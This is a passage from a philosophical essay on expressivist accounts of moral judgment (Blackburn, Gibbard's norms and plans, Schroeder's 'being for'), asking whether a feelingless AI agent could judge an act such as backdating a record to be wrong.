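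A person's attitudes can also conflict with her attitudes about them. In Harold's example, Adam condemns torture without exception but comes to disapprove of condemning anything without exception when keeping to that would do more harm than good. If he also comes to believe that torture sometimes does less harm than the alternatives, he disapproves of his own condemnation. Harold thinks Adam should then give up the condemnation, because a person's higher-order attitudes usually better reflect what she stands for. He thinks taste is different. Betty prefers the poet Ogilby to Milton, and she may go on preferring him even after she decides, on the critics' advice, that she ought not to.

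### What each step requires

A being has a mere preference for accurate records if it tends to choose them over false ones when little else is at stake. To be hostile to backdating, it must also work against its own and others' backdating, and be willing to give up some of its other aims to do so. If Blackburn's structure is rooted in sentiment, this hostility must also involve an emotion such as anger or contempt, or at least develop from one.

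To want others to share its hostility, a being must be able to distinguish what people do from what they care about, and it must aim to change what they care about, not just get them to comply. To be hostile to those who do not share its attitude, it must treat their indifference as a reason to oppose them, even when they have done nothing else. On the practical reading, withholding trust or cooperation for that reason would be enough.

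Holding a value does not depend on how high a being stands on the staircase. A person may value playing the cello without caring whether anyone else does. To value accurate records, a being needs a lasting concern for them and a further concern to keep that concern, so that it would resist being made indifferent. Experiments on how language models respond to attempts to change their values are relevant to whether the models meet this condition. If Blackburn's "or" merely lists two signs of one state, the being may also need to be able to feel pain when a false record goes through.

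## Gibbard's norms for guilt and resentment, and his plans

Blackburn ties moral judgment to the emotions without saying exactly how much a judge has to feel. Allan Gibbard gives feelings a more definite place, because he thinks moral judgments are about them. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he argues that someone who thinks an act is wrong accepts norms according to which it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent him. The judge herself may feel nothing at the time. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard recast the theory in terms of plans.

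### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

Gibbard's theory rests on a speculation about human evolution, which he restates in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2007). People often act out of habit or emotion, as a dog does when it chases a squirrel. But they also have language, so they can discuss situations that are not in front of them. Suppose Gibbard feels a flash of resentment because you took the piece of cake he was hoping for. The resentment may subside when he reflects that you had as much right to the cake as he did. If it does not, and he complains, the others at the table may correct him. Resentment that never responded to such talk could lead to harmful quarrels, so natural selection may have favoured people who could govern their feelings with words.

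For Gibbard, a norm is a sort of imperative, such as "Do not falsify records." Accepting a norm has two marks. One is a tendency to avow it in open discussion, where people drop their self-censorship and expect one another to be consistent. The other is "normative governance", the influence of such discussion on what people later do, think and feel. A clerk who accepts the norm against falsifying records will speak up for it. If a colleague points out that he rounds up his own timesheets, he will feel some pressure to stop or to explain the difference. He will also be moved to enter the true date on a record.

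For Gibbard, acceptance is whatever state of mind produces both effects, if any does. In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), he concedes that standard psychology recognises no such state, and that his account fails if the evidence turns out not to support one.

People can also follow norms that they do not accept. Gibbard's main illustration is Stanley Milgram's research on obedience. According to W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram asked participants to give someone an electric shock after each wrong answer, and the person answering was secretly working with the experimenter. Many participants continued even though the shocks seemed to cause great pain. Gibbard thinks that such a participant accepted norms that, on balance, prohibited cooperating, but cooperated because he was in the grip of other norms, such as politeness and doing one's part. Training or habit can lead a person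 to follow such a norm even if he would not defend it in discussion.

The clerk might likewise tell the manager that backdating is wrong and then enter the false date, because he has always done what managers ask. He accepts the norm against false records but is in the grip of a norm of obedience. We could tell which norm he accepts by which one he would defend once the manager had left.

Milgram's participants may not be a clear example of such a conflict. Künstler (2024), in *Understanding the Actions of Milgram's Subjects*, discusses a "normative approach" on which they were following explicit rules that they already had a justification for, not submitting to authority. If so, some of them may have accepted the norms they obeyed. But Gibbard's point requires only that the conflict be possible, and the clerk's case is an ordinary example of it.

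In *Some problems for Gibbard's norm-expressivism*, Sinnott-Armstrong (1993) argues that Gibbard's definition of acceptance demands too much. He could conclude that he is morally required to report his betting income and still have no motivation to do so, if he is sure that nobody will catch him. If accepting a norm requires being governed by it, he does not accept this one, though he seems to have made the moral judgment. If avowing a norm is enough, the theory loses the link to motivation that made it expressivist. Students who argue for nihilism just to see whether they can defend it would then also count as accepting it.

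Milgram's participants suggest part of an answer, since a norm can influence a person somewhat even when that person acts on other motives. A man with no tendency to report the income is a harder case. Gibbard would probably have to say that the man does not fully accept the norm.

### The analysis of "wrong"

Gibbard reaches guilt and resentment in steps, which Björnsson and McPherson quote from the 1990 book. Applied to backdating, they are as follows:

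1. Backdating is wrong if it violates a certain kind of standard for ruling out actions.
2. The standard is of that kind if a person in a normal frame of mind would be to blame for violating it because he was not motivated enough to keep to it.
3. He would be to blame if it would be rational for him to feel guilty and for others to resent him.
4. To think these feelings rational is to accept norms that permit them.

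In the first three steps, Gibbard defines one evaluative word in terms of another, and a cognitivist could accept all three. Only the fourth step is expressivist, because there he describes the judge's state of mind instead of defining a word.

Suppose the manager calmly enters the false date himself because he cares more about avoiding the fine than about keeping the record accurate. When the agent calls this wrong, it expresses acceptance of norms that permit the manager to feel guilty and others to resent him. These norms are for someone who considers the matter with full but impartial engagement, so a reason for anger that only the manager's rivals have does not count.

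Because Gibbard's account refers to a normal frame of mind, an act can be wrong even if nobody is to blame for it. In his example, a grieving person who lashes out at a friend offering condolences may act wrongly, but the grief excuses it. Similarly, a clerk who falsifies a record on the day his wife dies violates the same standard as the manager, but his colleagues may have no reason to resent him.

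Gibbard, like Blackburn, has to account for "if" sentences. He describes a judgment by which combinations of a complete set of facts and a complete system of norms it rules out. Someone who thinks backdating is wrong rules out every combination on which it is not wrong. Someone who thinks that if backdating is wrong, then so is getting a colleague to backdate, rules out every combination on which backdating is wrong but getting a colleague to do it is not. Together, these judgments rule out every combination on which getting a colleague to backdate is acceptable. A person who holds both but denies that getting a colleague to backdate is wrong has therefore ruled out every combination.

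Sinnott-Armstrong grants that this works within its limits, but points out that a realist could use the same device, for instance to analyse claims about causes. He also doubts that Gibbard can say what is bad about inconsistency without appealing to truth. Gibbard's answer in 1990 was that inconsistent people drop out of normative discussion or others stop taking them seriously. But people don't stop talking to their boss just because the boss's views are inconsistent.

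### Plans for being someone else

Gibbard begins *Thinking How to Live* by describing a psychology of thinking and planning that certain imaginary agents might have. He argues that expressivism would be true of their judgments about what to do, and then proposes that human beings have the same psychology (Pettit 2006, *On Thinking How to Live*).

On this account, to think that one ought to do something is, roughly, to plan to do it. People plan for situations they may never face, such as a fire in the building, and Gibbard extends this to other people's situations. If the agent thinks that the manager ought to enter the true date, it plans to do so in the case where it is the manager, with everything about him the same, including his job, his past and his dread of the fine.

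Gibbard needs this strange contingency so that different people can plan for the same thing. Suppose the agent planned only for itself to be at the manager's desk, and the deputy planned only for herself to be there. One could plan to enter the true date and the other the false one without any conflict. If both plan for *being the manager*, nobody could carry out both plans. (Whether plans about oneself can put two people in disagreement at all is something that Núñez disputes.)

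Nobody has a plan for everything, so Gibbard also imagines completed states of mind, which he calls hyperstates. Morton, in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, describes a hyperstate as a consistent extension of a person's present state of mind, with a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every contingency. She is already committed to exactly what she would accept in all of her hyperstates. Hyperstates serve much the same purpose as the earlier combinations of facts and norms.

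A plan can contain more than a judgment does. The agent might see no reason to prefer either of two formats for the true date, and pick one without thinking that it ought to use that format. Gibbard therefore identifies the judgment with an earlier stage of planning, when the planner forms preferences and restrictions on preferences. To think an option okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. To think that one ought to take it is to think that taking it is okay and that not taking it is not okay.

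So far this explains "ought" but not "wrong", since a person may think she ought not to wear brown shoes without thinking it immoral. Gibbard explains "wrong" through plans about feelings. If the agent thinks it wrong of the manager to backdate, it plans to resent him for it and to feel guilty in the event of being him.

### What changed between the two books

Björnsson and McPherson note that Gibbard considers the later account a development of the earlier one, and both explain wrongness by the feelings that an act warrants. The main difference lies in the basic state. A being that never avowed anything could not accept a norm in the 1990 sense, but it could presumably make contingency plans on its own. Planning is also a familiar activity, whereas norm acceptance is a state that psychologists might never find. (Gibbard did not give up the earlier idea, since in 2022 he still explains normative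 thinking by the acceptance of norms.)

Plans apply to feelings less easily than norms do. People carry out plans by choosing, and Gibbard admits that nobody can choose what to feel. He answers that feelings respond to some extent to judgments about whether they are warranted, as his resentment over the cake might. It is therefore somewhat *as if* people planned them.

### Whether the judge must be able to feel guilt

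On Gibbard's analysis, guilt is part of what a moral judgment is about, and a person can have views about a feeling she cannot have. A carpenter who lost the capacity for fear could still think it makes sense to fear an unguarded saw, and could teach her apprentices that it does. She would know fear by its causes and by what it makes people do. Gibbard characterises guilt in a similar way. Certain kinds of things people do typically make them feel guilty, and guilt shows in their manner and typically moves them to apologise and make amends. An observer could learn all this without ever feeling guilty.

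But accepting a norm involves being governed by it. A childless man may accept norms about how parents should grieve that have not yet affected his feelings but would if he were a grieving parent. A being that cannot feel guilt may face situations that call for guilt every week, and a norm for guilt will still have no feelings to govern. The norm could, however, lead the being to tell the manager that he should feel guilty, treat his apology as appropriate, and regard its own lack of guilt as a defect. The being would then avow the norm and follow it in part, which is more than merely professing it but less than fully accepting it.

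Under Gibbard's account of contingency plans, an agent without feelings could plan to feel guilty in the event of being the manager, since that event includes having his emotional capacities. It could also plan to feel resentment in the event of being the inspector. This offers a way around the problem that planning to feel what one cannot feel seems impossible, just as nobody can plan to run a mile in one minute, however much she would like to.

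This does not help when the manager asks the agent to do the backdating. The agent's reply, "That would be wrong", is then about its own conduct, so the contingency it must plan for is being itself. It would have to plan to have a feeling that it knows it will never have. It could therefore condemn the manager for backdating but not itself, which is odd. Norms handle this case better, because they can apply to someone who cannot comply with them. People say that a remorseless murderer ought to feel remorse, and they do not take it back when they learn that he is incapable of it. A norm that prescribes guilt for falsifying a record can likewise apply to an agent that cannot feel guilt.

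Gibbard's plans for being other people also raise a doubt. For human beings, thinking about imaginary cases is partly a rehearsal for similar ones they may face later, but a being without feelings would have no feelings of its own to rehearse.

Gibbard seems to lean towards the view that moral judgment requires the capacity to feel guilt. He says in passing that any beings who reason about what to do are answering questions of "ought", at least implicitly, but that "beings with our own psychic makeup make specifically moral claims". His definitions do not strictly exclude a judge who cannot feel guilt, but they suggest that such a judge would have complete judgments about what to do and less complete ones about what is wrong.

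Gibbard's description of guilt mentions its causes, expressions and tendencies. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the description could not rely on how guilt feels, because guilt feels different to different people. A being that is affectless only in the weak sense might therefore have a state that works as guilt does, and norms could govern that state, but a being that is affectless in the strong sense has no such state.

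### From guilt to feelings of obligation

Gibbard has since changed his mind about which feeling matters most. People feel guilt and resentment about acts already done, but they also ask whether an act is wrong while deciding whether to do it. In *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices* (2022), Nye proposes that to think an act wrong is to think it fitting, on balance, to feel obligated not to do it. He describes this as a guilt-tinged aversion to the act itself, like the sense that one "just can't" leave someone in trouble. This aversion differs from a fear of feeling guilty because it would give you no motive to take a pill that prevented the guilt.

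Gibbard accepts this proposal. He also describes a case in which you should have one of the two kinds of feeling but not the other. Suppose the only way to save a group of people is to sacrifice your own daughter, and that you morally ought to do it. Gibbard thinks you should feel obligated in advance to sacrifice her, yet ought not to feel guilty afterwards if you save her instead. He says he is puzzled about why.

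The revision slightly strengthens the case that an agent without feelings could make moral judgments. Much of feeling obligated is motivation, and an agent that treated making a false entry as out of the question would have that motivation. It would still lack the tinge of guilt, unless it had some state that worked as guilt does.

### Whether guilt already contains a moral judgment

Gibbard's analysis is circular if feeling guilty partly involves thinking that one has done wrong. It explains the thought that backdating is wrong in terms of norms for guilt, and would then explain guilt in terms of the thought that one has done wrong. Gibbard saw this problem and denied that guilt includes such a thought.

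The best evidence for him is guilt that people consider misplaced. Nye imagines breaking a friend's lamp despite taking every care. He feels guilty but is sure that he did nothing wrong. If his guilt contained the judgment that he had done wrong, he would be contradicting himself, and we would expect the contradiction to affect what he infers about similar accidents or whether he thinks he deserves reproach. It need not affect either. Nye argues similarly against the weaker idea that guilt involves only an appearance of wrongdoing, as a visual illusion involves an appearance that one does not believe, because breaking the lamp need not even seem wrong to him.

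Nye also asks his opponents what the supposed judgment is. People have thought it wrong to harm others, to clone animals, to swear and to neglect religious rites. It is hard to find anything these judgments share except that the people who make them consider guilt and anger fitting.

Even if guilt contains no moral judgment, we may need moral judgments to recognise it. Sinnott-Armstrong considers vegetarians who feel bad after eating meat. Their culture does not treat eating meat as a fault, they do not look guilty, and they have nobody to apologise to. He thinks we call their feeling guilt because they believe they did wrong. He also recalls that, where he grew up, people considered it wrong to put the fork on the right of the plate. An observer listing a culture's standard examples of fault has to leave that one out, which apparently requires already knowing that it is a matter of etiquette.

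Gibbard could reply that the vegetarian's feeling resembles standard guilt in other ways, for instance by making her resolve not to do it again. The fork case is harder for him to answer. An observer might notice that people later laugh about a breach of etiquette but not about a betrayal, but this may not hold in societies that take etiquette very seriously. The lamp case shows that a person can feel guilty without making a moral judgment, but not that anyone could tell guilt from embarrassment without knowing which faults people consider moral.

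### The wrong kind of reason for guilt

Gibbard keeps moral judgment out of guilt, which exposes him to another objection. If guilt is just a feeling with certain causes and effects, a person might favour feeling it for reasons unrelated to wrongdoing. Kauppinen (2009), in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, imagines that Bill Clinton considered guilt over his affair appropriate because it would help him to show sincere contrition and mend things with his family. Clinton might still have been convinced that the affair was harmless. Kauppinen also quotes a case from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who challenged Gibbard's account in 1994. You dismiss a foreign housekeeper because his presence makes your children unhappy. D'Arms and Jacobson say that it makes sense to feel guilty, and doubly so for pandering to the children's bigotry. Kauppinen adds that you might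 still think dismissing him was right, all things considered.

Clinton's reason concerns the benefits of feeling guilty, and Gibbard can answer that benefits do not make a feeling *warranted*. A large bribe might give you a reason to admire a bad poem, but it would not make the poem any more admirable. Nye identifies judgments of warrant partly by their effects. Thinking that guilt fits what you did tends to make you feel guilty directly, whereas thinking that guilt would be useful makes you look for a way to produce it. He adds, following D'Arms and Jacobson, that this direct influence may not always distinguish the two kinds of judgment.

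Gibbard's answer therefore relies on an unexplained notion of warrant. He more or less admits this, saying that he might count as a "warrant primitivist". He hopes to identify the notion through its role in human psychology. He takes D'Arms and Jacobson to deny that a feeling's usefulness has any bearing on whether it is warranted. He hopes that it has some bearing, but he has no account of how.

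The housekeeper case needs a different reply, since your guilt there responds to what you did to him. On Nye's account, a consideration is a moral reason against an act if it counts in favour of feeling obligated not to do it, but the act is wrong only if that feeling is fitting on balance. So you can recognise a serious moral reason against dismissing him and still deny that the dismissal was wrong. This seems to describe the case fairly, though it explains your reluctance beforehand better than your guilt afterwards.

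If "guilt is fitting" differs from "guilt is useful" partly in its direct effect on the judge's own guilt, a being that feels no guilt has to distinguish them another way. It could ask whether the reason for guilt is a fact about the act or an effect of feeling guilty. That the next inspector will rely on the false date is a fact about the backdating, whereas a calmer home life for the manager would be an effect of his feeling guilty.

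### The conditions for norm acceptance and for planning

A being can accept a norm against falsifying records only if it has language and can discuss situations that are not present. It must tend to avow the norm when it speaks freely, defend it, and adjust its other positions for consistency. The same state must also influence what it does when it meets such a case, although stronger motives may prevail. A being that followed the norm from training alone would be in its grip without accepting it. To judge backdating *wrong*, it must accept norms about guilt and resentment, or on the revised account about feeling obligated. Those norms can govern its words and conduct even if it feels nothing, but they can govern its feelings only if it has feelings, or states that work as feelings do.

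A being plans if it can represent contingencies, including the contingency of being someone else, form preferences among the options in them, keep its plans consistent, and act on a plan when the occasion arises. None of this requires public avowal or emotion, and it is enough for judgments about what to do. To judge that backdating is wrong, a being must also have something like plans for guilt and resentment. It could make these plans for people who can feel guilt and resentment, but not for itself if it has neither those feelings nor states that play the same role.

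## Schroeder's attitude of being for

Blackburn and Gibbard both offered accounts of "if" sentences in reply to Geach. Mark Schroeder argues that expressivists had not yet explained even the word "not", and that explaining it narrows down which attitude moral judgments could express. He calls this attitude *being for*, and developed the idea in his 2008 book *Being For*. He is not an expressivist himself, but wanted to see how far he could take the view.

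### The problem with "not"

Geach's objection about "if" sentences, known as the Frege-Geach problem, also applies to sentences with "not", such as "lying is not wrong". Since R. M. Hare's 1970 reply, expressivists have accepted that they need rules for deriving the attitude a complex sentence expresses from the attitudes its parts express. The rules must also explain the logic of these sentences, for instance why accepting both "lying is wrong" and "lying is not wrong" is inconsistent.

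That pair ought to be the easiest thing to explain, so Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, starts there. He takes from Nicholas Unwin the observation that "Jon thinks that murdering is wrong" has three places for a "not":

- Jon does not think that murdering is wrong.
- Jon thinks that murdering is not wrong.
- Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong.

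The first sentence is true if Jon has never thought about murder. The second means that he thinks murder is permissible, and the third means that he thinks it is obligatory. If thinking murder wrong is just disapproving of it, then "Jon does not disapprove of murdering" translates the first sentence, and "Jon disapproves of not murdering" translates the third. Nothing translates the second, because "Jon disapproves of murdering" has only two places for a "not".

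Schroeder proves that "murdering is not wrong" cannot express disapproval of something else, if disapproval of two things clashes because the things are incompatible. If "whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act *x*, then *x* must be incompatible with whistling in order for that disapproval to clash with disapproval of whistling. Likewise, if "not whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act *y*, then *y* must be incompatible with not whistling. But then anyone who does *x* is not whistling and anyone who does *y* is, so *x* and *y* are incompatible, and disapproval of one clashes with disapproval of the other. Nobody could then consistently think, as nearly everyone does, that it is all right to whistle and all right not to.

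The sentence "disapproving of whistling is wrong" expresses disapproval of *disapproving* of whistling. An expressivist who appeals to higher-order attitudes might suggest that "whistling is not wrong" expresses the same attitude, but the two sentences differ in meaning. A person may think that whistling is not wrong and that disapproving of it is not wrong either. Schroeder, in *Getting Noncognitivism out of the Woods*, raises this kind of objection to a proposal by Ralph Wedgwood and credits the point to Mark van Roojen.

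Most expressivists have introduced a second attitude, tolerance, and said that "murdering is not wrong" expresses tolerance of murder. Schroeder grants that they can do this, but they then have to explain why it is inconsistent to disapprove of something and tolerate it, which is not obvious if the two attitudes are simply different. They also need more attitudes. "Murdering is wrong and stealing is wrong" expresses neither disapproval nor tolerance of any one thing, so they need a third attitude for it, a fourth for its negation, and so on without end. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept this. Schroeder objects that they describe what each attitude would have to be like but give no reason to think that any such attitude exists.

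Schroeder makes a similar complaint about Gibbard's hyperstates, which are completed states of mind. Gibbard identifies the thought that murder is not wrong as whatever state conflicts with all the hyperstates in which murder is wrong, but he does not say what that state is or why it conflicts with them.

The problem concerns thought as well as language. As Schroeder points out in his reply to Wedgwood and others, everyone needs an account of what it is to *think* that stealing is not wrong, whatever they say about the sentence. An AI agent that judges one correction to a file permissible and another wrong must be in two different states, and an expressivist has to describe both.

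### Splitting disapproval in two

Schroeder asks why "grass is green" causes no such trouble. If it expressed an attitude towards grass that had no parts, called believing-green, we could say what "grass is not green" expresses only by inventing another attitude, believing-not-green, and insisting that the two conflict. We avoid this because the state it actually expresses has two parts, the general attitude of belief and the property of being green, and the "not" can go between them.

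Schroeder therefore splits disapproval in the same way, into a general practical attitude and a relation to the thing disapproved of. His main example, which he takes from Gibbard's 1990 book, is that to disapprove of murder is to be *for blaming for* murder. This gives each of the three sentences its own translation:

| Sentence | With disapproval | With being for |
|---|---|---|
| Jon does not think that murdering is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of murdering | Jon is not for blaming for murdering |
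| Jon thinks that murdering is not wrong | (none) | Jon is for not blaming for murdering |
| Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong | Jon disapproves of not murdering | Jon is for blaming for not murdering |

On this account, to tolerate murder is to be for *not* blaming for it. Disapproval and tolerance are thus the same attitude, being for, with incompatible objects. They conflict for much the same reason as the beliefs that grass is green and that it is not.

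"And" and "or" go in the same place as "not", inside the attitude but outside the blaming. This is enough to deal with Geach's kind of argument. Write *a* for blaming for backdating and *b* for blaming for getting a colleague to backdate, and read "if" in the logician's way, so that "if P then Q" means "Q or not P":

- Backdating is wrong: FOR(*a*)
- If backdating is wrong, then getting a colleague to backdate is wrong: FOR(*b* or not *a*)
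- Getting a colleague to backdate is not wrong: FOR(not *b*)

Nobody can do all three of the things in brackets. A woman who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion is for things she cannot all do, just as someone with inconsistent beliefs believes things that cannot all be true. On Blackburn's early account, she resembled someone who breaks a promise despite disapproving of doing so. On Schroeder's account, her mistake has the same form as a mistake about when the inspection took place.

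Baker (2018) points out in *Expression and Guidance in Schroeder's Expressivist Semantics* that Gibbard's theory already has this structure for "wrong". Planning not to resent people for backdating differs from planning to resent them for not backdating. Baker thinks Gibbard's difficulty is with "ought". If thinking that one ought to jog is simply planning to jog, there is again no place for the middle "not".

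### Transmitting inconsistency

All this assumes that being for is what Schroeder calls inconsistency-transmitting, which means that it is inconsistent to hold the attitude towards inconsistent contents. Belief and intention transmit inconsistency, so the agent would be making a mistake if it believed both that the inspection was late and that it was not, or if it intended both to enter the true date and not to enter it. Wondering does not, because the agent can, without making a mistake, wonder whether the inspection was late and also wonder whether it was not late.

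If being for were like wondering, a person could be for blaming and for not blaming with nothing amiss, and the explanation of "not" would collapse. Schroeder does not prove that being for transmits inconsistency. He argues that expressivists may assume it because intention seems to be an example of a practical attitude that does. (Whether such a clash also puts two *people* in disagreement is a separate question.)

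### Belief as a kind of being for

People combine moral and factual claims in one sentence, as in "Backdating is wrong or the inspection was on time". Anyone who accepts this sentence but also thinks that backdating is not wrong and that the inspection was not on time is inconsistent. Schroeder can explain the inconsistency only if all three sentences express the same attitude towards conflicting contents. Expressivists can't say that this attitude is belief, as cognitivists can, so Schroeder concludes that they must treat ordinary beliefs as states of being for.

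Schroeder proposes that believing something is being for *proceeding as if* it is so, which means taking it as settled when deciding what to do. If the agent believes that the inspection was late, it is for taking this as settled when it fills in the record or works out when the next inspection is due.

This creates the opposite problem, since there are now too many places for a "not". Being for not proceeding as if the inspection was late is different from being for proceeding as if it was not late. An agent that had lost the file might be for the first without being for the second. Schroeder (2011), in *Two Roles for Propositions*, sets out his solution, which he calls biforcated attitude semantics. A belief consists of two states of being for, and doing what the first is for entails doing what the second is for. To believe *p* is to be for both members of this pair:

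⟨proceeding as if *p*, not proceeding as if not-*p*⟩

The first entails the second on the assumption that nobody can take both *p* and not-*p* as settled. To negate a pair, we negate each member and swap them round, so that ⟨A, B⟩ becomes ⟨not B, not A⟩. Applied to the belief that *p*, this gives:

⟨proceeding as if not-*p*, not proceeding as if *p*⟩

This is the belief that not-*p*, as it should be, but "or" is harder. The rule makes the belief that the inspection was on Monday or Tuesday partly a matter of being for either proceeding as if it was on Monday or proceeding as if it was on Tuesday. But the agent may take it as settled that it was one of the two days without taking either day as settled. According to Mabrito's (2009) review of *Being For*, Schroeder finds two ways to give such sentences the right content, but they require several further assumptions about proceeding as if.

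The 2011 paper also analyzes moral judgments using pairs. On its account, thinking that murder is wrong is being for both members of ⟨avoiding and disapproving of murder, disapproving of murder⟩. Someone who thinks murder is *not* wrong is therefore for not disapproving of it, but she need not be for not avoiding it, since she may have other reasons to avoid it.

On Schroeder's theory, a system that is not for anything has no beliefs, not even that the inspection was late. A machine therefore could not know all the facts while lacking the general attitude of being for. An agent that has beliefs already has the attitude that moral judgments require, so the only remaining question is whether it can have that attitude towards blaming. Schroeder recognises that this is a surprising result for expressivism, since many people became expressivists because they thought that moral judgment could motivate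 and belief could not.

The conclusion holds only if a single attitude must explain every inconsistency, and Mabrito doubts this. He suggests that two attitudes might be inconsistent when a person cannot achieve the aims of both. David Velleman proposed that to believe something is to accept it with the aim of thereby accepting a truth. Mabrito adds that to disapprove of stealing might be to regard it with the aim of thereby bringing about blame for stealing, and to tolerate it might be to regard it with the aim of not doing so. Disapproval and tolerance would then be inconsistent because no one could achieve both aims, although beliefs and moral judgments would remain different kinds of state. Mabrito offers only a sketch, but if it worked, the well-informed machine without moral attitudes would be possible again.

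### What could play the part

As Baker stresses, being for is a theoretical posit, and Schroeder does not identify it with any attitude people ordinarily talk about. He describes it as a very general positive attitude towards a property one might have, such as blaming people for murder. Someone who is for a property tends to acquire it, other things being equal. In 2011 he called this tendency helpful but inessential, and said the theory needs only that states with incompatible objects clash. But an expressivist can hardly give up the tendency, since it is what makes the attitude practical.

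Intention is the obvious candidate for the attitude of being for. It is practical, it transmits inconsistency, and it takes complex contents. For example, someone can intend to phone the inspector if the log is missing. Some philosophers, however, think that conflicting intentions are inconsistent only because intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Schroeder mentions Michael Bratman's arguments against this view. If the view were correct, expressivists would lose their best example of a practical attitude that transmits inconsistency, and explaining belief in terms of intention would be circular. Intention may also require more commitment than moral judgment does, since a clerk can think that his friend was wrong to falsify a record, feel some inclination to blame him, and still intend to let it go.

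Desire motivates in the right way, but it fails the formal test because people can have conflicting desires without being confused. The manager, for example, can want to confess to the regulator and also want not to. When Schroeder calls being for "desire-like", he presumably means that it motivates, not that it is an ordinary desire.

Preference does better than desire, since nobody can coherently prefer confessing to not confessing and also prefer not confessing to confessing. But it fails when two options exclude each other without being direct opposites. A man who has applied for two full-time jobs may prefer having each one to not having it, because without it he will probably be unemployed. He cannot have both jobs, yet his preferences are coherent. Preferring one option to *every* alternative would pass this test, but such a preference is close to a settled choice and may be too decided,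 as intention is.

The remaining possibility is that being for is a basic state with no everyday name, which we would identify by what it does. Gibbard treats norm acceptance this way, and nothing is wrong with the approach in principle. But Schroeder criticised Horgan and Timmons for describing attitudes and merely hoping that they exist. He improves on their view by positing one attitude instead of endlessly many, but someone still has to show that it exists. Mabrito likewise argues that anyone who assumes that being for transmits inconsistency must explain both the attitude and inconsistency, just as those who rely on tolerance must.

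The familiar state closest to being for is probably a standing policy, such as the clerk's policy of checking every date against the log. The policy guides what he does, though he may not follow it when he is in a hurry, and he could not coherently also have a policy of not checking. Since a policy is a general sort of intention, evidence of intentions in language models would bear on whether they can have the attitude of being for.

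### Feeling and blame

Schroeder's description of being for does not mention feeling. The attitude has a direction, tends to produce action, and must not have inconsistent objects. An agent could have an attitude that meets these conditions without feeling anything.

Being for blaming may still involve feeling, as part of what the attitude is about. If blaming someone means resenting him, then an agent that thinks backdating is wrong is for resenting people who backdate. An agent that cannot resent anyone could perhaps still be for this, but the attitude could never lead it to resent them, as it normally would. Gibbard's norms for guilt raise the same problem for a being that cannot feel guilty. If blaming is instead something one does, such as recording the breach, demanding an explanation and no longer accepting the manager's signature, an agent without feeling could both be for blaming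 and do it.

Schroeder is not committed to blame. He says that "wrong" could equally involve being for *avoiding* an act, or any number of other relations, and that he needs only one example. But not every relation would work. If avoiding an act simply means not doing it, then not avoiding backdating is the same as backdating, and so is avoiding not backdating. The thought that backdating is permissible would again be the same as the thought that it is obligatory. The relation must therefore be something other than simply doing or not doing the act. Blame meets this condition, and so does avoiding in the everyday sense of steering clear, since a person who does not steer clear of dogs need not own one. Neither has to be a feeling. In the 2011 version, however, the relation includes disapproving, so we still have to ask whether that disapproval is a feeling.

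### Baker's and Brown's objections

Baker's objection concerns sentences such as "Murder is wrong, but not blaming for murder makes sense". On Schroeder's account, the first half expresses a commitment to blame. Baker uses "makes sense" for judgments that settle what to do or feel, so he thinks the second half commits the speaker to not blaming. The speaker's commitments conflict, and expressivists ought to explain why. But the second half must express being for some relation to not blaming, and Schroeder does not say which relation would produce the conflict.

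Baker tries several candidates for the relation. If the relation is recommending, there may be no conflict, because an untroubled hypocrite can recommend against blame and go on blaming. If the relation is doing the thing, "blaming does not make sense" becomes equivalent to "not blaming makes sense". If the relation is being for, the conflict appears, but "Jogging makes sense" would express being for being for jogging, and no ordinary statement would express just being for jogging. Two people could then disagree about jogging with no way to state their disagreement, although it would be very useful to have one. Perhaps they could use commands such as "Jog!", but Baker replies that some valid inferences would still be impossible to put into words.

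A defender of Schroeder can deny that the speaker is incoherent. Suppose a safety officer thinks that backdating is wrong but has found that blaming people only makes them hide their mistakes, so she concludes that it makes sense not to blame them. She may be torn, but she does not seem irrational. Baker's argument depends on the premise that it is irrational to be for blaming someone and yet not blame them, whereas Schroeder claims only that people tend to do what they are for. The reply seems right about the officer, but expressivists still have to explain judgments about what one ought to do all things considered, which seem more closely tied to action than a mere tendency would allow.

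Brown (2022), in *Against Being For*, attacks Schroeder's account of factual belief, on which believing something is being for proceeding as if it is so. This was meant to distinguish factual beliefs from moral ones. But an agent that thinks backdating is wrong also treats that as settled when deciding what to do, so it seems to be for proceeding as if backdating is wrong. Schroeder distinguishes propositions, which people believe and which are true or false, from representational contents, which mark differences in how the world is. He could stipulate that an agent can proceed only as if a representational content holds, and that "backdating is wrong" has no such content. Brown answers that Schroeder would then be assuming the psychological difference between factual and moral beliefs that his theory was supposed to explain.

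Schroeder could also say that proceeding as if murder is wrong just is disapproving of murder, while proceeding as if the cat is on the mat is a relation to a representational content. Brown objects that this relation is still unexplained, since people seem to take propositions as settled in both cases when they deliberate. Perhaps the two states differ in what they respond to, because the agent will stop treating the inspection as late after learning from the log that it was not. But moral judgments respond to facts too, and a defender would need to explain how their response differs. Brown admits that some other relation might work. The objection doesn't challenge being for as an account of what moral and factual beliefs have in common, but it removes Schroeder's reason for calling only the factual ones descriptive.

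Schroeder himself doubts that the theory works for natural language. In *Synopsis of Being For*, Schroeder (2009) says that it cannot handle tense, words such as "might" and "must", or "most". Mabrito explains that a sentence must express a pair of attitudes, one of which commits the speaker to the other, and that Schroeder found no suitable pair for sentences governed by "most". Schroeder concluded that expressivism is coherent but very unpromising as an account of the languages people speak. By 2009 he was a little more sympathetic and thought the problems worth further work. These doubts also affect the theory's psychology, since the main reason to believe in an attitude of being for is that it makes the semantics work.

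### The conditions for being for

A being is for checking dates if it is in a state that, other things being equal, tends to make it check them, and if it would be inconsistent for it also to be in that kind of state towards not checking them. The tendency alone is not enough, since a marble in a bowl tends to roll to the bottom without being for anything. The being must also be able to apply "not", "and" and "or" to the things it is for, so that having no view about blaming is a different state from being for not blaming.

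To judge that backdating is wrong, a being must be for blaming people for backdating, or be for some other relation that plays the same role in the theory. It must therefore be able to represent both the act and the blame, but it needs a capacity for feeling only if blaming requires one. To believe that the inspection was late, it must be for treating it as settled that the inspection was late, and for not treating it as settled that the inspection wasn't late.

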